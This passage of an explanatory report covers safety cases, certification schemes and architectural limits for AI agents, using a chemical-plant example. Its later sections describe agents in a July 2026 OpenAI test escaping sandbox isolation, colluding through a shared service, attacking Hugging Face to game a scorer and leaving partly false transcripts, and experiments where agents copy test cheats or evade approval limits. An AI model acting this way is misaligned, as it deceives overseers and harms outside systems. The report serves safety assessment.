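6. Integrate it into the system and check it there.

Each stage of AMLAS produces evidence and part of the argument. AMLAS suits a model trained for one job, such as recognising a leaking seal in a photograph. It is harder to use with a general-purpose language model from another company, because the plant can't inspect the training data and may not know when the company changes the model.

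*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which agents tend to lack. It offers reusable templates of claims, arguments and evidence for situations such as changing models and tests with no known right answer. The paper's description of agents fits the model better than the software around it. A plant can fix the boundary of what the agent may do and keep it through many changes of model.

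*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) starts from a register that links each of an agent's abilities to a risk, then to controls and tests. In its medical example, a diagnostic agent has read-only access to patient records and sends any change of treatment to a doctor. The paper also proposes a score for how well the agent's safeguards cover the listed risks. The register would be good raw material for a safety case, but the plant would still have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, because a high coverage score doesn't show that.

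*A sketch of an AI control safety case*, which Korbak and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to a full argument for an agent. A hypothetical AI company uses an agent internally and claims that it won't leak sensitive data. The main evidence comes from a red team that builds models to attempt the leak while the company's safeguards are running. The company then has to show that the red team tried hard enough, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that it estimated the remaining risk conservatively. The plant could copy this method by replacing its agent with one that tries to burst the pipe, which might well include trying to cancel the trip's yearly test.

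## Conformity assessment and certification

A company can write a safety case for its own agent, but its customers, insurers and regulators may want an independent check, which certification provides. The certificate's value depends on what the assessor examined and what has changed since.

### From a clause to a certificate

Suppose the chemical plant wants a certificate stating that its maintenance agent can't set the pump pressure. It needs:

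1. A clause that is plainly true or false, such as "the agent's account shall not have write access to the pump controller".
2. An agreed method of checking. The assessor could read the controller's list of accounts and then try to change a setting from the agent's account.
3. An assessor whose competence and independence someone else has checked, which is called accreditation. The certifier BSI holds it from three bodies for ISO/IEC 42001, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.
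4. A defined product, meaning the versions of the model, instructions, software and tools that the assessor examined, with their access rights.
5. Surveillance, or repeat checks while the certificate is valid.
6. A way to withdraw the certificate. If an old service account with write access turns up in March, buyers shouldn't still be relying on the certificate in June.

### Products, management systems and people

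"Certified" can describe an agent, the company that runs it or a person who works there.

| Certificate for | What the assessor examines | What it shows about the plant's agent |
|---|---|---|
| A product | One version of the agent, by inspection and tests | Whether that version met the clauses on that day |
| A management system | How the company assigns responsibility and handles risks | That someone should be reviewing the agent, but not what it can access |
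| A person | Knowledge and experience | Nothing directly, though a trained engineer may notice more |

Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit of a company's AI management system. The first stage covers the system's documents and design, and the second covers how well it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with annual upkeep. The training company PECB also certifies people as lead auditors or lead implementers for the standard. A supplier could therefore advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for both its company and its staff even if no assessor had examined its agent.

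### Three sample clauses

The clause "The agent has a monitor" is the easiest of the three to check, because the assessor only has to find the monitor in the running system. But a monitor that records every action and blocks none would also pass. A more useful clause would state the quantity monitored, its limit and the required response, such as switching to the simple controller when pressure reaches 9.35 bar. The assessor could then test whether the system responds as required.

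Assessors need both inspection and testing to check the claim "The agent blocks every unlisted network destination." Testing every destination is impractical because trying each of the 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses once, at a thousand attempts a second, would take about 50 days, and IPv6 has vastly more addresses. Inspection can cover them all at once if the firewall refuses everything by default and the agent has no other route out.

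The tests then look for routes that the inspector missed. One is the domain name system (DNS), because an agent can hide data in the website name it looks up, even if the firewall blocks the connection that follows. A single leak means the agent fails the clause. An agent that passes could still send the plant's drawings through a listed destination, such as the supplier's mail server.

No assessor can determine whether "the agent remains under meaningful human control", because two assessors could disagree about "meaningful" and "remains" is a prediction. The plant could replace part of this requirement with clauses on the stop button's delay and the share of planted errors that operators refuse. To show with 95% confidence that operators refuse at least 90% of such errors, the assessor needs 29 representative trials without a miss, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. This would be a demanding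 clause, given that coding testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Meeting it still wouldn't show that the operators understand the agent, which many people would include in meaningful control.

| Clause | Inspection | Test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a monitor | Settles it | Not needed | Whether the monitor prevents anything |
| Blocks every unlisted destination | Settles most of it | Finds missed routes | Leaks through listed destinations |
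| Remains under meaningful human control | Can't settle it | Can measure parts of it | What "meaningful" requires |

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for agents. The scheme has more than 50 requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

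The process begins with a decision about which agents to assess and usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the company close them and does the technical testing, while an accredited auditor collects evidence and writes the report. BSI, for instance, audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, an auditor with provisional accreditation, describes a review of production code, configuration and logs, followed by thousands of adversarial prompts.

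Inspecting the running configuration has an advantage over a management-system audit because an assessor could find a forgotten password there. Test prompts are also useful, within limits. If 3,000 independent attack prompts all failed, the success rate for similar prompts would probably be below 1 in 1,000, but an attacker who studies this particular agent will send different prompts, and their success rate could be higher.

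Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author has joined the AIUC-1 consortium, describes AIUC-1's requirements. Several concern architecture, including those on access privileges, unauthorised actions and unsafe tool calls. The requirements that apply depend on what the agent can do, so an agent that only writes text has to meet fewer. The safety domain mostly concerns harmful outputs, so the plant would still need a separate assessment of the risk of burst pipes.

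According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, companies must appoint outside experts at least every three months to test for unauthorised actions and access to restricted information, with a report as evidence. This clause requires a test to take place, so a buyer should ask to see what the test found.

Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools, data flows and conditions of use to include. A vendor could submit an agent for certification with an ordering tool switched off, then sell it with the tool on. Zeltser advises buyers to check exactly which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

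### IEEE's programme and drafts, and GB/Z 185

IEEE offers individuals and organisations a certification programme called CertifAIEd, whose criteria are transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These matter for a system that screens job applicants, but an agent could do well on all four and still have write access to safety-critical equipment, such as a pump controller.

Three IEEE drafts could eventually give assessors better methods:

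- P7022, IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Generative and Agentic Artificial* Intelligence in Enterprise Applications, will define measures such as the rate of unsupported claims, along with requirements for tracing a prompt to an action. Its scope excludes controls on multi-step autonomous planning. IEEE approved the project in March 2026.
- P8000.1 will set out a method for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems. Its working group approved a first draft in April 2026, according to IEEE.
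- P3777, IEEE's *Standard for Benchmarking and Performance Metrics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents*, will define benchmarks and reporting rules, with yes-or-no measures wherever possible. IEEE approved the project in December 2025.

P7022 might help an assessor trace the 12 bar figure in a proposal to a supplier's email. However, it excludes planning over several steps, which is awkward because such planning is a large part of what makes a system an agent. Yes-or-no measures make results easier to compare, but they can hide how bad a failure is, since proposals of 10.1 bar and 20 bar both count as breaking a 10 bar limit.

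Registration under China's GB/Z 185 checks only an agent's identity, and because the series is guidance, a certifier can enforce little of it. The planned mandatory Chinese standard on agent applications could be a firmer basis for certificates.

### The European route

The EU AI Act gives legal effect to harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard and reviews the result. If the review is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a high-risk system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider can also comply without the standard, but must then show for itself that its system meets those requirements.

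So far, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft) is the only standard to have completed this route. It covers the quality management system of a company that provides AI. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and the Commission published its reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard changes rather little for an agent's architecture, since it concerns the provider's duties under Article 17 to organise, document and control its work, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything". The presumption of conformity doesn't extend to human oversight or cybersecurity.

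ISO/IEC 42001 is not a substitute, because the Commission's AI Office found it not fully aligned with the Act (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*).

The standards closer to the agent are unfinished. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the remaining standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month.

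| Standard | Subject | A question it bears on at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 (published) | Quality management | Who approves a change to the agent? |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | How much can the agent do without a person? |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | What does it propose when a sensor fails? |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Which component enforces access rights? |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Do the same technicians always get the worst jobs? |
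| prEN 18284 | Data quality | Do its data include the pumps it will work on? |

The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

The plant's agent may not be high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but the plant's safety component is the trip, which contains no AI. The European Union (2026) also aimed to apply the term "safety component" more narrowly when it amended the Act. The agent might still qualify as high-risk if it chose technicians by how they had behaved on earlier jobs, because the list also includes tools for managing workers.

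Conforming to a harmonised standard does not always require an outside assessor, even for a high-risk system. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most systems on the Annex III list do the assessment themselves.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge the drafts. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the organisations write them.

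### What the European rules lack for agents

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU AI Act and the January 2026 draft standards. The Act has no separate category for agents, though its definition of an AI system clearly includes them. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance on agents, autonomous tool use or behaviour that changes during operation. Surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late for the draft cybersecurity standard to reflect them.

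The paper identifies four problems specific to agents, here with examples from the plant:

- Limits on access have to sit outside the model, not in its instructions.
- An agent trained by trial and error may learn to evade oversight, for instance by splitting one large purchase into several that need no approval.
- People affected by a chain of actions may not know that an agent was involved. A technician may not realise that two companies' agents arranged the job.
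- Behaviour can drift during operation until nobody can tell whether the system still matches the one that the provider assessed.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift can't be traced cannot currently satisfy the Act. This is a strong legal claim that no court has confirmed. Most of the draft standards were confidential, so the paper mainly infers from the Act what a standard would have to contain. The reasoning is still persuasive, because a provider that can't tell how its agent has changed has little basis for declaring that the agent still meets the requirements.

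They advise providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, because legal duties depend on these more than on architecture. The same architecture could bring heavy duties in a recruitment agency and almost none in a warehouse. Assessors of architecture need the same inventory, since they can't check the limits on an unlisted connection.

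### When the agent changes

An agent's behaviour can change a great deal while its architecture diagram stays the same.

| Change | Example at the plant | What the assessor should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the model but keeps its name | Behaviour tests, including how often the agent and its checker fail together |
| Instructions | A new line tells the agent to close jobs quickly | Tests of the tasks it affects |
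| Tool | An update lets the ordering tool cancel orders too | The access check and tests of the new function |
| Memory | The agent stores a false limit of 12 bar | A check of where stored facts came from |

The plant couldn't keep up with reassessing everything after every change, although that would be the simplest remedy. Suppose it changes the model four times a year, the instructions monthly and the tools six times a year. Those 22 changes would come every 2.4 weeks on average, while an AIUC-1 assessment takes at least four weeks. The count excludes changes to the agent's memory, which happen every day.

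Scheduled tests are more practical. Zeltser reports that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits, and Resilient Cyber argues that a single assessment reveals almost nothing about an agent's behaviour six months later. If a change comes at a random time, the average wait for the next test is about six weeks with quarterly tests and six months with annual ones. But if the agent changes 22 times a year at even intervals, the version that passed a quarterly test will be replaced within about 2.4 weeks, and the next test is 13 weeks away. The plant should therefore retest after a change of model rather than wait for the next scheduled test.

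Another remedy is to agree on some changes in advance. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. The plant could plan for its engineers to add data sheets to the agent's memory, and test the agent with many different sheets. A limit copied from a supplier's email would fall outside that plan. Nannini and colleagues regard the line between expected adaptation and substantial modification as one of the hard problems for agents. The line is hard to draw because thousands of small expected changes can add up to a large one.

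Architecture helps certification most when an agent's model is replaced. If the assessor tested the block between the agent and a pump controller with a program that requests every tool, a new model doesn't invalidate the result. The assessor only has to repeat the test when someone changes the accounts, tools or network. A certificate could therefore have two parts, a lasting one for boundaries and a short-lived one for behaviour tied to named versions. A more capable model might still find an old service account that both the assessor and the previous model missed, so a new model is a good reason to search the boundaries for such gaps again.

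Conformity assessment depends on companies keeping track of the whole system, and many may not. OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, covers 26 organisations that build or deploy agents and that reported how they manage them. Only eight described risk assessments that included the agent's tools, memory and connections as well as its model. The other 18 may do more than they reported, but organisations that volunteer such reports are probably more careful than most.

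### Safety or market access

Certificates have commercial uses. Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, describes AIUC-1 on its page *AIUC-1 Certification* as a structured way for buyers to assess risk. Zeltser considers buyer demand the clearest reason for a vendor to get certified.

Critics argue that commercial incentives can compromise certification. AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Vendors also choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

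AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. This is a good answer to the extent that AIUC pays the claims. A company that earns a commission while another insurer carries the losses has much less reason to be strict.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also argues that developers have a conflict of interest when they choose their own auditors, and proposes compulsory liability insurance so that insurers risk their own money on each assessment. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives an example of how strongly a lack of insurance can restrict trade. Tankers carrying Iranian oil couldn't unload without liability cover, and exports plummeted. If insurers insisted on certification for agents, companies would need it even where no law required it. But premiums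 reflect the claims insurers expect to pay, so harm that never leads to a claim would have little effect on premiums.

Market access and safety can also support each other. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model whether a platform, such as a supplier's ordering site, should be able to refuse a customer's agent merely because it is software. In their preferred arrangement, a certified agent has a protected right to use the customer's account, but the site may refuse uncertified agents. This gives developers a reason to build in revocation, record-keeping and limits on data. The paper's simulations use assumed values, so they show that the incentive could work but not how large its effect would be.

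Both a supporter and a critic of AIUC-1 find its safety domain weak. Resilient Cyber, which supports the scheme, is least enthusiastic about this domain because it considers it opaque and subjective. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the domain's requirements. The certificate is probably most useful for access rights and tool calls, where an agent's failures can be observed, and least useful for broad promises to prevent harm.

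To find out whether certification reduces harm, researchers would have to compare incidents among certified agents with those among similar agents that never applied. AIUC-1 is too new to have a long record. The comparison would have to account for careful companies being more likely to apply, since their agents might have fewer incidents even if certification had no effect.

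## What architecture cannot settle in open environments

A safety case holds only under the conditions it states, which engineers call the operational domain. The plant's claim about pump 4, for example, assumes a working trip. Agents with web access or general tools often work in open environments, where nobody can list the inputs, other actors or possible events in advance. Architecture can still limit what such an agent does, but it can't identify everything the agent might encounter.

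### Operational domains

The idea of approving a system only for stated operating conditions comes from automated driving, where a manufacturer might approve a car's self-driving mode only for motorways in dry weather. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extends it to AI in general. Most audits examine a model's general properties, but Khlaaf argues that without stated operating conditions, a general model has so many uses, and therefore so many risks, that evaluating its safety becomes "intractable".

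Bensalem and colleagues, who proposed the three layers of checks, list five kinds of condition that a domain should cover. The plant can specify these conditions for its maintenance agent, but would struggle to if the agent also had a web browser.

| Condition | Maintenance agent | Same agent with a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Physical surroundings | Listed pumps and pipes | Also whatever a website can set in motion |
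| What the agent perceives | Named sensors, supplier emails | Any page, by any author |
| Time and occupancy | No repair crew on the line | Sites change at any hour |
| Authority | Approved suppliers and spending limits | Each site has its own rules |
| Social limits | No access to staff rosters | Personal data about strangers |

Bensalem and colleagues would also vary the agent's freedom inside its domain by changing its level of autonomy, its permitted tools and the number of steps it may take before a checkpoint. On a night shift with one operator, for example, the plant could let the agent read sensors and draft work orders but make it stop at a checkpoint after ten steps.

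The 2026 paper *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* distinguishes agents by the range of tasks they support. For example, an airline agent may only look up tickets, issue refunds and do similar jobs, so its domain is fairly easy to write down. An agent that watches a computer's screen and controls its keyboard and mouse can do almost anything its user can.

Engineers can't list everything an agent might read, but they can get around part of the problem by listing what it can change. Nobody can predict which web page will mislead the plant's agent, but the agent can only propose a setting, whatever it reads. This works if the possible effects are few, but a browser logged in to the company's accounts has too many.

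### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers harm that a system causes when nothing in it has broken, because of a gap in its specification or a limit on its performance. An example is a camera that mistakes a shadow for a car. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it would not cover the forged supplier email.

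ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas. Suppose a data sheet gives a pump's pressure as 7 bar absolute, which is about 6 bar on an ordinary gauge, and the agent proposes a gauge reading of 7 bar.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the software converts the units | Area 2: engineers know that the agent confuses them |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unfamiliar data sheet that the agent reads correctly | Area 3: nobody has noticed the confusion |

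Engineers try to move scenarios from area 3 to area 2 by discovering them, and then to area 1 by fixing them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI agents that invent layouts for a simulator. If a layout makes the navigation software break a safety limit, engineers have found an area 3 scenario. But a simulator can only reveal hazards its builders made possible in it.

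The standard also requires evidence about the unknown hazards that remain. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain its example of automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes for no reason may cause a rear-end collision, so unintended braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If drivers travel M kilometres a year and have A such collisions, the average distance between collisions is

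B = M/A.

With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, B is 2 million kilometres. If unintended braking occurs independently and at a constant rate, a test fleet must drive about 3B, or 6 million kilometres, without a single case to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to shorten such tests and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads. For more highly automated cars, the same method gives distances too long to be practical.

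The method suits agents even less well. Roads change slowly enough that kilometres driven this year are decent evidence about next year, but websites change daily, a company may replace its agent's model several times a year, and attackers adapt to both. It is also unclear what unit of testing would replace the kilometre, since a thousand sensor readings test an agent much less than a thousand unfamiliar websites do. ISO 21448 also requires monitoring during use to check whether the original risk estimate was right, and that requirement would work well for agents.

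### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox that OpenAI intended to isolate it from the other agents and from the open internet, apart from a few controlled services.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

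Many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents were wrong about the scorer, because most already had an answer it would have accepted and so gained nothing from the attack.

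| What the design relied on | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents can't communicate with each other | About 1,200 did |
| Agents can't reach outside systems freely | Some did, and broke into them |
| Monitoring exposes suspicious activity | It did, but the tests continued |
| Transcripts show what each agent did | About 7% of those METR evaluated were false in places |

The third row is the most useful for anyone designing a monitor. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert in June led staff to the same kind of activity, but the staff on call advised that the tests didn't have to stop. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A system with a good monitor could fail in the same way if it has no rule about who must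 respond to alerts.

METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of which they had to analyse with AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The false entries they found were small tests, and they saw no agent succeed in altering the original record behind the transcripts. Their remit did not include assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

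OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It reports that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. It also says its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results are encouraging for its products, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other such incidents across the major AI companies.

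### Hazards nobody listed

Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Under ISO 21448, an impossible task would be a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a weakness into dangerous behaviour. Engineers usually look for such conditions in broken sensors or hostile emails, and can easily overlook an unsolvable task. Staff at the plant could create one by asking their agent for a seal that no supplier makes.

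Bensalem and colleagues argue that agents' possible failures are open-ended, so testing alone can't provide enough assurance for dangerous work. The best reply is that a safeguard can work without detecting the cause of a hazard. The plant's trip stops the pump at 10 bar whether the cause is a forged email, a confusion of units or something no one has thought of. But someone had to list a burst pipe as a possible harm before anyone installed the trip.

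Records of near misses give a rough idea of how much is still missing from the list. A standard statistical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

P(next event is of a new kind) ≈ N₁/n,

where n is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If the plant has recorded 200 near misses and 12 kinds have occurred once, about 6% of future near misses should be of a new kind. The estimate doesn't show how harmful they will be, and it assumes that conditions stay the same. A new model or tool could make it useless overnight.

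### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

Suppose the agent schedules the yearly service of the main cooling pump for Tuesday. A day after placing that order, it books an electrical test for the same Tuesday, and the test switches off the backup pump. Each order is routine, but together they leave the reactor without cooling.

A monitor that checks one action at a time would pass both orders. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, notes that blocking individual unsafe actions can still leave it unclear whether the whole task is safe. The Cloud Security Alliance makes a similar point about break-ins, where only the sequence of actions reveals the attack.

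Testing every sequence of tool calls is infeasible. With 20 tools, a ten-step task has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10 trillion, before counting the values the agent passes to each tool.

The safety-drift tests by Yu and colleagues show how an agent can come to cause harm through small steps. Four of the seven models used their tools after refusing, and some attempted a deletion they had refused. Yu and colleagues blame the software loop, which treats a refusal like any other text and gives the model another turn. They would have the software end the run instead.

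The four-in-seven result is weak evidence about how common the problem is. Each model did the task only once in this setting, so the true share among similar models could be from about 18% to 90%. The scoring was also strict, because any use of a tool counted as a failure. Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, refused and then did nothing, so models that refuse don't always go on to act.

Checking the resulting state is often better than checking the actions. The rule "at least one cooling pump must be in service" blocks the second order however the agent arrived at it, and it covers all 10 trillion sequences. But state checks work only for harms that software can recognise in the state of the plant. Leaking confidential drawings in several small pieces, for example, doesn't affect the pumps. To catch that, the plant would need a monitor that follows whole runs, and such monitors raise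 false alarms.

### Agents that copy one another

A safety case may rest on tests of a single agent, while the plant runs twenty agents that read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether this matters, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that Vaid fixed their design and analysis before collecting the data.

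Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Its instructions were not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task it couldn't complete. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating. In most experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each piece marked "accepted" or "rejected".

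Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. The table shows how this changed.

| Situation | Cheated | Comparison | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | Saw only honest work | 4% |
| Worked alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% | Saw an empty record, not told this | 6% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | After seeing an empty record | 32% |
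| New problem for a fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | Notes from an agent that saw an empty record | 32% |
| Had a cheating neighbour in a network of 256 | 44% | Had none | 2% |

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. The "accepted" label seems to act as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows agents how to pass a test that legitimate code can't.

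Warnings helped if they came early. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The experiments establish cause and effect well because Vaid changed one feature at a time, but they are less informative about how often this happens in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Four in five agents used the same OpenAI model. The total counts an agent once for each round it worked, so it overstates the number of separate agents.

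Models differed greatly in how they responded to an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 encountered one 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) reports a similar result from 200 runs of Claude Code on a code project in which Mawer had planted an approved cheat. No run copied the cheat, but none removed it. However, Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a good result for one model doesn't establish how its maker's other models will behave.

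The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the same kind of spread in mathematics. The system automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library. After one agent found a way to pass false proofs, others came across those proofs while looking for good techniques. It is less clear how much the agents in the OpenAI incident influenced each other. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent probably wouldn't have found the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

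Architecture can reduce this kind of copying because somebody decides what goes into the shared record. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Suppose an agent at the plant closes the order for a trip test by copying last year's readings, and the work-order system accepts it. If other agents can look up that order as an example, the practice could spread to every trip test on the site. The plant could stop this by having a technician confirm each reading before other agents can see the order. It should also test its agents together, since testing them one at a time in Vaid's study would have shown a cheating rate of 7% instead of 94%.

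### Agents that find flaws in their own boundaries

A boundary that holds against one model may fail against a more capable one. OpenAI concludes from the incident that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It recommends several independent controls for each purpose. It also recommends that organisations repeatedly have their own AI agents try to break these controls, because small changes to a system can accidentally open gaps.

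Independent controls help much less if agents can share what they find. Suppose two barriers each have a flaw, and an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding either one. These figures are invented. A lone agent gets through both barriers once in a million attempts. With 1,200 agents that can't communicate, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.12%.

If they can communicate, one agent can find the first flaw and another the second. The chance becomes

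(1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰)² ≈ 49%,

or about 400 times as high. Sharing defeats both barriers even though they have no flaw in common, so it adds to the problem of common-cause failure. METR found that the agents in the incident reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone. Separating agents from one another therefore protects all the other boundaries too, and the plant should test that separation especially hard.

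Boundaries that don't depend on software weaken more slowly. However well an agent can program, it can't connect to a trip that has no network cable. A capable agent would have to go through people, for instance by persuading a technician that the trip is faulty and needs bypassing. But few of the systems that agents use can have such a safeguard, because an agent that writes software or buys parts has to be connected to something.

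### Should standards fix an architecture now?

Bensalem and colleagues want to require layers that assessors certify independently. Nannini and colleagues, in their study of EU law, also conclude that limits on an agent's access must sit outside the model. Such rules are attractive because an inspector can check compliance today, whereas nobody can yet predict everything a model will do by inspecting it.

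The OpenAI incident is a hard case for this view because the environment had sandboxes, network restrictions and monitoring, and could well have passed an inspection that covered only those parts. A minimum standard would have needed at least two further rules, requiring capable agents to attack the boundaries before use and tests to stop after a breach. Inspectors could check compliance with both, so the incident is a reason to strengthen the minimum standard rather than abandon it.

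Goal-based standards state what a developer must show and leave the design open. The case for them comes mostly from outside the field of AI agents. ISO and IEC's drafting rules and UL 4600, the standard for self-driving vehicles, both tend toward this approach, and ISO 21448 also offers a "general argument framework".

The fear of obsolete designs is reasonable. OpenAI built its test environment around the threats it understood at the time, and a standard that had copied that environment in the spring would have needed rewriting by August. Box-ticking is also a danger, and Khlaaf warns that misusing the language of compliance can create a false sense of safety.

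But goal-based standards have a similar weakness. A developer could have sincerely argued in June that its agents couldn't communicate, and an assessor would have had to think of the shared service to object. Goal-based standards also rely on operating experience to expose unknown hazards, as with the millions of kilometres for emergency braking, but agents that change every few months don't accumulate that experience.

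A third view is that the model's own behaviour has to be trustworthy, because boundaries weaken as models improve. Of those involved in the incident, OpenAI comes closest to this view. It has set stricter requirements throughout development for a model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend. METR wants investigators to find out what motives drove such incidents and how training produced those motives. Neither organisation proposes to do without boundaries, and OpenAI is also building more isolated sandboxes.

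Vaid's results are good evidence for this view. With the same instructions, tools and shared record, one model nearly always copied an accepted cheat and another never did. Once the cheat had been accepted, no change to the architecture in those experiments made as large a difference as switching models did.

Khlaaf raises the strongest objection, which is that a system can do exactly what its makers intend and still hurt people, so good alignment isn't the same as safety. The plant's agent might raise the pressure at a supervisor's request and burst a pipe that neither knew was corroded. The test evidence is also limited, because Claude's perfect record in 84 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.5% in similar conditions and is weak evidence about different ones.

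The first two camps disagree less than they appear to. A standard could require that agents have no way to pass information to each other except through a recorded channel, and let the developer choose how to achieve this. The assessor would test the design by having capable agents try to break it. Such a rule wouldn't go out of date when sandboxes change.

The assessment would depend heavily on the assessor's agents. If a company has an internal model far more capable than any the assessor can use, the assessor could certify a boundary that the company's agents would cross in a day. To prevent this, the company would have to give the assessor access to that model, in an environment whose boundaries nobody had yet tested against it.
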